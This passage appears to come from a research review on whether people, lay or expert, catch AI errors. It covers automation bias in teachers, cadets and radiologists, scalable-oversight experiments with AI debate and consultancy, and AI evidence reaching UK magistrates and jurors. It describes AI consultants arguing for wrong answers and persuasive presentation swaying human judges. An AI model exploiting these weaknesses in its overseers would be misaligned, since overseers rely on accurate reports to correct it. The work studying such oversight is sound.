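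But those experts, unlike the online workers, had both a stake in the task and the knowledge to do it. A magistrate deciding on bail has only the stake. A stake can make people read more carefully, but it can't teach them what a rainfall model should contain. Shaw and Nave found that paying for each correct answer and giving immediate feedback improved accuracy, although wrong AI answers still lowered it.

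Real overseers also have advantages that the experiments removed. A councillor can ask the author a question, and a magistrate can discuss the case with two colleagues and a legal adviser. But in the experiments, errors were common and participants were usually told to look for them, while magistrates with a full list of cases may see one bad report in fifty, without warning.

People with a great deal at stake don't always report checking AI advice. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 accounts by Reddit users who had taken AI advice on their own legal problems, including evictions and disputes over wills. Only 17% described checking the advice independently, for example with a lawyer, an official source or another AI model. About 20% asked other Reddit users before acting. Most mentioned neither, though some may have checked without saying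 so. The most common independent check the researchers describe was asking a second AI, which will often make the same mistakes as the first. Users who wanted other people's opinions got most of them in technology forums, where a post drew 38 replies on average, compared with two or three in legal forums.

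## Do specialists check better?

If lay overseers miss errors because they don't know the subject, a council can solve the problem by paying a hydrologist to read its flood reports. But the hydrologist may miss errors too if the cause is that checking is dull, rushed and unrewarded. Experiments on online workers can't show which explanation is right, because those workers usually lack both the knowledge and a reason to care.

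An overseer can also be competent in three ways. The first is knowing the subject, such as how rainfall models work. The second is knowing how the AI system typically fails, for example by inventing sources. The third is knowing how to review work, including which pages deserve the time and when to form an opinion before reading someone else's. A hydrologist may know the subject well but lack the other two kinds of competence.

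### Teachers who had the answer in front of them

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece in which subject knowledge hardly mattered. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. Some teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and others that an AI system had.

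The mark was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh condition, where four of the five answers were right, and 2 in the lenient condition, where only one was right. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. In the harsh condition, teachers were off by an average of about 1.4 points when they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 when they thought it came from an AI. The AI label added an estimated 0.3 points (22%) to the error after adjustment for differences between the teachers. In the lenient condition, the averages were about 1.9 for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

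The AI label made teachers slower to correct a mark only when the mark was too strict. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both conditions.

For lay oversight, the label probably matters less than the size of the gaps under both labels. The teachers' marks were still out by roughly half to two-thirds of the original error. Ignorance of the subject can't explain this, because they had about 20 years of experience on average and could find the fair mark just by counting the right answers and doubling. Some may have disagreed with such a mechanical way of marking, or disliked giving anyone 2 out of 10. They also had little at stake, since the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

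### Cadets and the wrong aircraft

Training seemed to help in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and university-educated. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

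In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases (143 of 1,592) and cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. The cadets still did much better, but both rates are about twice the overall figures.

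Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets were no readier than the public to accept correct advice, because 45.1% of the public's cases and 44.4% of the cadets' counted as rejections of it. This conclusion is less well supported. The percentages are based on 1,592 and 516 cases, which almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as rejecting good advice. Cadets were probably right at first more often, so they could have been more willing to take correct advice when they needed it, even though the percentages are similar.

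It isn't clear what protected the cadets. They knew more about AI than the public, and West Point teaches them to work with it, but knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in untimed practice, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. Practice scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice either, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The survey dates also differed, with the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025.

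### What subject knowledge adds

Radiology gives better evidence about subject knowledge, because researchers can compare people at different stages of the same training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and for each trainee about half of the estimates were badly wrong.

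Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For trainees in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Both groups did the same task under the same conditions, so time and incentives are unlikely to explain the difference. The advanced trainees also recognised the wrong estimates. They typically rated their confidence in them at 1 out of 5, while the early-stage trainees typically rated theirs at 3.

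*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped less. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

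The formula for a meaningful check can show what these results would mean in practice. Here h is the share of cases that readers got right despite wrong advice, and f is the share they got wrong despite right advice.

| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Review helps only if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% | 67% of the time |
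| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% | 91% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

Expertise raised the limit by more than 20 percentage points in both experiments. But if the AI were right 95% of the time, even the advanced trainees would lower its accuracy to about 91%. These are rough figures from small groups, and the trainees read descriptions instead of images.

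In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. A hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists could catch an error. Similarly, a council choosing a reviewer would learn more from testing candidates on a few reports with planted errors than from a long record of approving good ones.

Specialists can also be too quick to object. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount good advice and novices tended to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

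Knowledge and effort are hard to separate completely, because knowledge makes checking easier. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as an output becomes harder to confirm independently. An advanced trainee may see at a glance that a risk estimate is absurd. Someone without the training would have to look everything up, so a shortage of time weakens their check more.

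### Time pressure and unfamiliar tasks

Time pressure affects specialists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

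In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and gave up a right answer in 38. The study's 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 cases as a share of all assisted estimates, not just those where the AI was wrong. Some experts might have changed their minds even without the AI, since estimates like these vary. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI's help.

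Participants made 19 of these harmful changes in the half with a ten-second limit and 19 in the half without one. But the estimates that resulted from these changes were worse under the limit, missing the true figure by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues didn't test whether they judged its advice better or just took less of it, good and bad.

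Familiarity with the task may matter as well. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, the studies that found no automation bias all used experts doing their own kind of task. Three of the nine studies that did find bias also gave experts a realistic task from their field, but their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the other six. In two others, people with relevant training did a task outside their normal work. For example, medical students labelled articles by topic.

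The survey's explanation is a lack of incentive, but another possibility is that expertise is narrow. Knowing medicine doesn't make someone good at classifying articles, just as knowing the law doesn't make a judge good at DNA statistics. Either way, a council would do better to ask someone who works on flood models than a distinguished engineer from another field.

### Graders who did the work again

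Subject experts may not know how to oversee AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 experienced graders in computer science and psychology. The graders had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon realised they couldn't finish and that the AI was saving them almost no work. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Another had gone back to their usual way of marking because the answers looked like the exams they normally graded. Some felt frustrated or useless.

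In discussion, they came up with better plans. They suggested looking first at answers with full marks or none, at unusual answers, and at students who had narrowly failed. They also wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses so that they could start where it was least reliable. The researchers did not count the errors anyone caught, so nobody knows whether these plans would have worked.

Redoing the work can be an excellent check if there is time, and it avoids the risk of deferring to the AI. A hydrologist could build a separate flood model and compare the answers, but the council would then be paying for the analysis the AI was supposed to replace.

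### What people can learn quickly

The evidence that competence helps people check is strongest for competence in the subject, which also takes the longest to acquire. The radiology trainees who resisted wrong estimates were in at least their fourth year. Councils could not train their members to that level for each new topic, so they have to bring in a specialist when a decision depends on the method.

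People could learn about AI's typical failures much faster, but the results so far are mixed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which doctors with AI training could choose to consult a language model. Those who received some wrong recommendations were 14 percentage points less accurate, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk at a Saudi university. The summary describes the comparison group as unassisted, but the trial's abstract says it had error-free AI advice. Part of the difference may therefore come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Still, the training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from the AI's errors.

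General confidence with technology doesn't seem to be enough either. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who rated themselves highly on technology and on those with postgraduate degrees, but not on the others. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Knowing how a particular system fails might help more, and the graders in the workshops asked for this information. But it may go out of date whenever the company replaces its model.

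Warning people that AI makes mistakes takes only a minute. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't. This doesn't show that they could tell which answers were wrong, since a warning can also make people suspicious of every answer. Short lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations.

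Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the Greek experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that, as well as being told AI can be wrong, people need to see when their own judgement is likely to fail and to practise pushing back. The team is developing a course for teachers on this basis but has not yet reported whether it works.

Checking may be the most promising skill to teach, because some of it consists of simple habits. The graders worked out their better plans within a two-hour session. According to the survey of explainable AI studies, people also use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately if they form their own view before seeing its recommendation. But the pathologists and cadets also answered first, and some still gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

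Writing down a first answer also shows what the AI changed. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so students' sense of being influenced did not show whether the AI had helped them.

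Before opening it, a councillor who can't estimate the flood risk could still spend ten minutes listing what the report should cover. Anyone who wrote "new houses upstream" would be much more likely to notice that the report never mentions them. Nobody seems to have tested this on councillors, though the experiment would be cheap.

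## Does structured argument help lay judges?

A councillor can't learn hydrology before the next meeting, but they could question the AI that wrote the flood report, or listen to a second AI argue against it. Researchers study such methods under the name "scalable oversight", which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with encouraging results. It used two tasks on which an AI model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. One task used four-option exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story properly. Participants could ask the model anything before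 answering.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model did better than the model and better than they had done alone, so their review was a meaningful check. They learned to ask about single facts before asking the whole question, and to start a new conversation for each possible answer to see if the model contradicted itself. When working with stories, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the text for it.

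The experiment had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best performer in each group, because those two did better alone than the model did and so weren't suitable as non-experts. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which could teach them when to trust the model, and a magistrate rarely gets such feedback. Even when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

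### What the questions added

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts and found a less favorable explanation for the exam results. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

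A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. If people knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed the rest, they would score 57%, which is what participants scored alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%. Participants who used the model scored 75%. This doesn't prove that the questioning was useless, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations, and the model may have done worse on the questions that people couldn't answer.

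If the explanation is right, the gain depended on people having knowledge that the model lacked. It would shrink as models acquired more knowledge, and a newer model can probably answer nearly every exam question that a layperson can. A councillor who remembers the housing estate upstream can still add something, but only on that point.

Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the story task. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so the only shortcut was to accept the model's answer. People scored about ten points above the model's best score. This is better evidence that lay people can use an AI to check its own work, at least when they have a text to consult.

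### Reading both sides first

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, describes two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, which the researchers had chosen so that GPT-3.5, an early language model, got exactly three right on its own. People scored 55% without help, then questioned the model using tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants. Half of the 192 people first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

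After questioning the model, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Those who had read the two arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't, but this gap could be chance. The 73% score was also too close to 75% to show a difference.

The arguments did seem to help on questions that the model got wrong, where help mattered most. People who had read both sides were more accurate on these questions than people who hadn't, with no clear loss on the questions the model got right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

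Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies a false alarm rate of about 18%. At those rates, the check would help only if the model was right less than about 68% of the time.

Some of those 72 successes weren't really due to the checkers. In 20, the model changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the right one. In 40, the checkers caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. A newer model that contradicts itself less would give checkers fewer clues that it is wrong.

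### When research makes things worse

Participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and knew that such answers were usually but not always right. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

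People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Together they spent about 1,700 hours on research, if they all did as much as they were asked to do.

Participants rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct.

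Finding no errors is good evidence that there are none only if the search would probably have found them. A councillor who spends 20 minutes looking for problems with a rainfall model, without knowing what such problems look like, will usually find none, whether the model is good or bad. Finding nothing should therefore hardly change their opinion of the model, but it may feel like confirmation.

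When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Later participants also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research, even though they could earn $15 for each of up to 45 correct answers.

Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web without help from AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, beating all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer first makes good and bad researchers score more alike, though ten people are too few to be sure.

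### Debates with people who start out wrong

Debate is supposed to counter this by giving a second AI a reason to find evidence against the first. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In most experiments, researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several claims true or false before and after a session of about 11 minutes with GPT-4o.

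Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Many judges still changed their answers during consultancy. When the consultant argued for the truth, 75% of judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer. When the consultant argued for a falsehood, 51% of judges who had started out right abandoned the right answer.

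Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance. People with mainstream views improved with debate, but with consultancy, where they heard from a single persuasive AI, they fell from 63.4% to 55.9% despite having broadly accurate beliefs about the disease.

Carro and colleagues tested several methods on 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy gave no gain, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

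Accuracy started this low because of the experiment's design, so it doesn't show that lay people are usually wrong about science. Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technical subjects and balanced their participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe that US policy in the 1970s only supported early research into them, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The design let the researchers see whether debate corrected people who were wrong without misleading people who were right.

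The low start also makes the gain look larger than it is. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have improved from 41.3% to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. With roughly 100 people using each method, chance could also explain the gap between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. Rahman and colleagues' result is more convincing because their judges started above 50% and still improved.

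### Voting and talking

Magistrates and jurors decide in groups, so the results for groups matter. Carro and colleagues combined the separate judgements of people who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. A vote that gave more weight to more confident people was right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any method they tried with people.

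Voting strengthens whatever tendency a panel's members already have. If three people each have a 57.6% chance of being right and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 61% of the time. If each has a 41.3% chance, the majority will be right only 37% of the time. A panel is therefore most useful after something such as a good debate has made its members more likely to be right than wrong.

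Confident judgements were more often correct. After a debate, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were correct 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. Bowman and colleagues pooled four people's answers, weighted by confidence, and raised accuracy from 77% to 86% on the story questions and from 75% to 78% on the exam questions. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment became more confident in wrong answers after reading the same AI explanation. If all the judges have read the same misleading report, they may share both the mistake and the confidence, and weighting their votes won't help.

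Discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, members were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. The discussions lasted at most ten minutes, so this result is weak evidence about juries that deliberate for days. Still, a bench or committee could easily have each member write down an answer and a level of confidence before anyone speaks.

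Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, which may or may not behave like people. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority often gave way even when they were right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. If the same holds for people, having varied judges will matter more than having more of them, and requiring everyone to agree could lower accuracy.

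### What the judge can't see

Debate worked much better in an experiment where judges lacked access to a text rather than specialist knowledge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

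| Experiment | What put judges at a disadvantage | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | They couldn't see the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Technical claims and strong prior views | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar subjects, with half of the judges misinformed | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The 88% is close to the roughly 89% that people score when they can read the story themselves. But any fluent reader can understand a quotation from a story, whereas a councillor may not understand a sentence from a hydrology manual, even if a program confirms that it is genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. They also selected their judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who did best on measures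 such as the quality of their explanations.

Using AI models as judges, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debates where only the debaters could see a key text with debates where nothing was hidden. When the text was hidden, debate usually beat letting the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the text worked better still. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate helped weaker judges only slightly or not at all. This suggests that debate is better at conveying evidence than at making up for a judge's lack of skill.

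Letting judges question the debaters may also help less than hoped. Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished debate. Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds of argument were no better than one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, deliberately weakened AI judges did benefit from an extra turn.

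In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more, while more persuasive consultants made verdicts less accurate. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that presentation unrelated to correctness moved human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

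### Would it be better just to accept the answer?

Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy was easy to beat in their own results because the consultant was wrong half the time. Elasky and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy in one comparison came partly from consultancy doing unusually badly, though a smaller lead remained after they corrected for this. The realistic alternative to debate is to accept the answer of a system that is usually right, since a council wouldn't buy one that was wrong half the time.

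The formula for a meaningful check gives a simple rule here. Suppose a judge hears a debate without knowing which answer the AI favours, and picks the right side in a share a of cases, whichever side that is. If the judge's verdict then replaces the AI's answer, the detection rate is a and the false alarm rate is 1 − a. The check helps only if

a/(1 − a) > p/(1 − p), which means a > p

The judge has to end up more accurate than the AI was at the start. By this standard, Rahman and colleagues' judges could improve only on an AI that was right less than about 70% of the time, and Khan and colleagues' judges only on one that was right less than 88% of the time.

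A judge can do better by overruling the AI only when very sure. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were at least 75% confident about 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. If they had overruled the AI only on those questions, they could have improved on a system up to about 94% accurate. This is the best result for lay judges in any of these experiments, and it comes from the one with verified quotations and plain English evidence.

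A fairer test, which Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, lets the AI argue for the answer it favours, as it would in real use. Their AI judges believed the consultant about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On questions without a hidden text, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, so even a small drop in how often judges accepted its right answers could cancel out the gain.

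Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments comparing their methods with open consultancy, using human judges, and neither method clearly improved on it. They knew of no published test in which any method had improved on open consultancy with people judging a leading model. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues assigned their consultants a side rather than letting them choose, so their results don't show whether any method improves on open consultancy.

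*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most lay overseers are already in something like a consultancy, because they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer. A councillor who opens the flood report learns its recommendation before hearing any objection. Recchia and colleagues warn that this could bias the judge before a debate begins. A council could have someone else prepare the case for and against the wall, and let members vote before they learn the AI's recommendation. If the vote went against the AI, the council would have a reason to call in a hydrologist, which is safer than letting either the vote or the AI decide.

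## Magistrates and jurors facing machine evidence

A council that doubts a flood report can hire its own hydrologist, but a criminal court mostly relies on the prosecution or defence to bring an expert. The magistrates or jurors then decide based on what they have heard.

In February 2026 David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, wanted more "AI-assisted magistrates" and fewer jury trials, according to Coast FM's *Magistrates and judges to use more AI, says Lammy* (2026). Juries will now keep almost all Crown Court cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), but the AI plans continue. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* reported in June that they include AI legal assistants for Crown Court cases.

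In criminal cases, AI output could reach lay magistrates through the probation service. Lammy said probation officers have used an AI tool to transcribe more than 150,000 meetings with offenders, saving 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. Probation officers write the pre-sentence reports that magistrates read before choosing a sentence. If the tool turned "I stopped drinking in March" into "I started drinking in March" and the mistake reached the report, a magistrate would have no way of noticing. The officer or the defendant might notice, since both were at the meeting.

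Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when managing cases, according to Alliance News' *UK Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). Managing a case includes deciding which witnesses have to attend, so if a summary left out a disputed detail, the witness might not be questioned about it.

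Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, counted 45 tools in use or in development in UK civil, family and administrative justice. Only a small minority had a published evaluation. Policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether the oversight worked. The review excluded criminal courts, where magistrates do most of their work, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tested magistrates' oversight there. A simple test would be to give magistrates 30 case files, ten of them with planted errors, and count the detections and false alarms.

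Training plans don't fill the gap. The *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) supports, if funding allows, a recommendation to keep training on expert scientific evidence under review. The recommendation covers Crown Court judges and district judges but doesn't mention lay magistrates. The training that the response supports for magistrates is on case management, including how to fill in a form properly. A group of criminal justice agencies has agreed that AI must assist human decisions and not replace them, but this protects a defendant only if the human can tell when the AI is wrong.

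### Can jurors spot a flawed study?

Mock jurors are the closest substitute for magistrates in the research, since they are also lay people judging a defendant. In an experiment published in 2009 by the psychologists Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez, people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described a study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Some read about a sound study, and others read about one of three flawed versions. One version had no control group for comparison, another had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), and the third let the experimenter's expectations influence the result.

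Participants rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not above the other two flawed studies. None of the flaws, not even the missing control group, changed how credible they found the child or how well they thought the police had conducted the interview.

In a 2008 study by Lora Levett and Kovera, an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony whether or not the research behind it was sound. The study tested the usual answer to flawed expert evidence, that the other side will point out the flaw, by varying the quality of a defence expert's research and whether the prosecution called an expert to oppose it. Even when the opponent criticised the research methods directly, jurors were no better at telling sound research from flawed research. In signal detection terms, the opponent changed the jurors' criterion without improving their sensitivity.

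Jacqueline Austin and Kovera had a more encouraging result in 2015, when cross-examination about a missing control group helped jurors take account of it. The difference may be that the lawyer's questions taught jurors what to look for. But the lawyer has to know that the control group is missing, so with AI-written analysis, somebody on the lawyer's side must have read and understood the method.

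Deliberation could help too, because jurors differ in what they know. In a 2011 study by Valerie Hans and others, 480 people from a jury pool watched a recorded trial involving mitochondrial DNA. Those with more education and more courses in science and mathematics tended to understand the evidence better. If one person in five could spot a particular flaw, a randomly chosen jury of twelve would include at least one such person 93% of the time, compared with 49% for a bench of three and 20% for a magistrate sitting alone. Anyone who spotted the flaw would still have to persuade the others, and in the debate experiments a short discussion didn't make groups more accurate.

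### A match score from an algorithm

Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, gave 569 US adults part of the transcript of an attempted robbery trial. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a gun found in a car and a bullet from the scene. A firearms examiner said that the bullet matched the gun, that it didn't match, or that the comparison was inconclusive.

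For 259 participants, the examiner also reported a score from an algorithm. A gun barrel leaves scratches on the bullets it fires. The algorithm takes a 3D scan of the scratches, reduces them to a profile and compares the profiles of two bullets. It gives a score from 0 to 1, where a high score suggests that both bullets came from the same gun. The matching bullets scored 0.989 and the non-matching ones 0.034. Someone who had helped develop the algorithm then explained how it worked and its limits.

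Of the 259 participants who heard about the algorithm, 250 found its expert moderately or extremely credible, but only 65 said they fully understood the method. By contrast, 99 said they fully understood the examiner's own comparison. Some participants seem to have accepted the expert without following the explanation, which is close to deference.

Participants used the evidence sensibly. When the examiner reported a match, 62% would have convicted, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the bullets didn't match. On average, those who would not convict despite a match put the chance that the gun was used at 76% and the chance that Cole committed the crime at 60%. They recognized that linking a gun to a crime doesn't prove who fired it. Participants also didn't seem to mistake the match score for the probability of guilt.

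Still, the experiment doesn't show whether jurors would catch a faulty algorithm, because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner. Ratings were also so high in every group that any effect of the algorithm on trust would have been hard to see. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that future versions include stronger cross-examination about error rates and past wrongful convictions.

Jurors also struggle to interpret numerical evidence. Rogers and Vanderplas describe an experiment with fingerprint software that reports how many times more likely the observed similarity is if the same person left both prints than if different people did. This figure should multiply the odds that the print is the defendant's. Suppose the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 1,000. A figure of 10 raises the chance to about 1%, while a figure of 100,000 raises it to about 99%. Yet jurors' estimates did not differ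 significantly across figures from 10 to 100,000.

The wording of a statistic also affects how people interpret it. In a study of DNA evidence by Jonathan Koehler, people had to work out how many others in a population of 500,000 would match. 61% got it right when the match rate was given as a frequency, such as one in 1,000, compared with 42% when it was given as a probability, such as 0.1%. People were also more inclined to believe that the DNA was the suspect's when they saw the probability, although the two numbers meant the same thing. An AI system that drafts an expert's report could therefore influence a verdict through its choice of format, even if everything in the report is true.

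### Would a judge do better?

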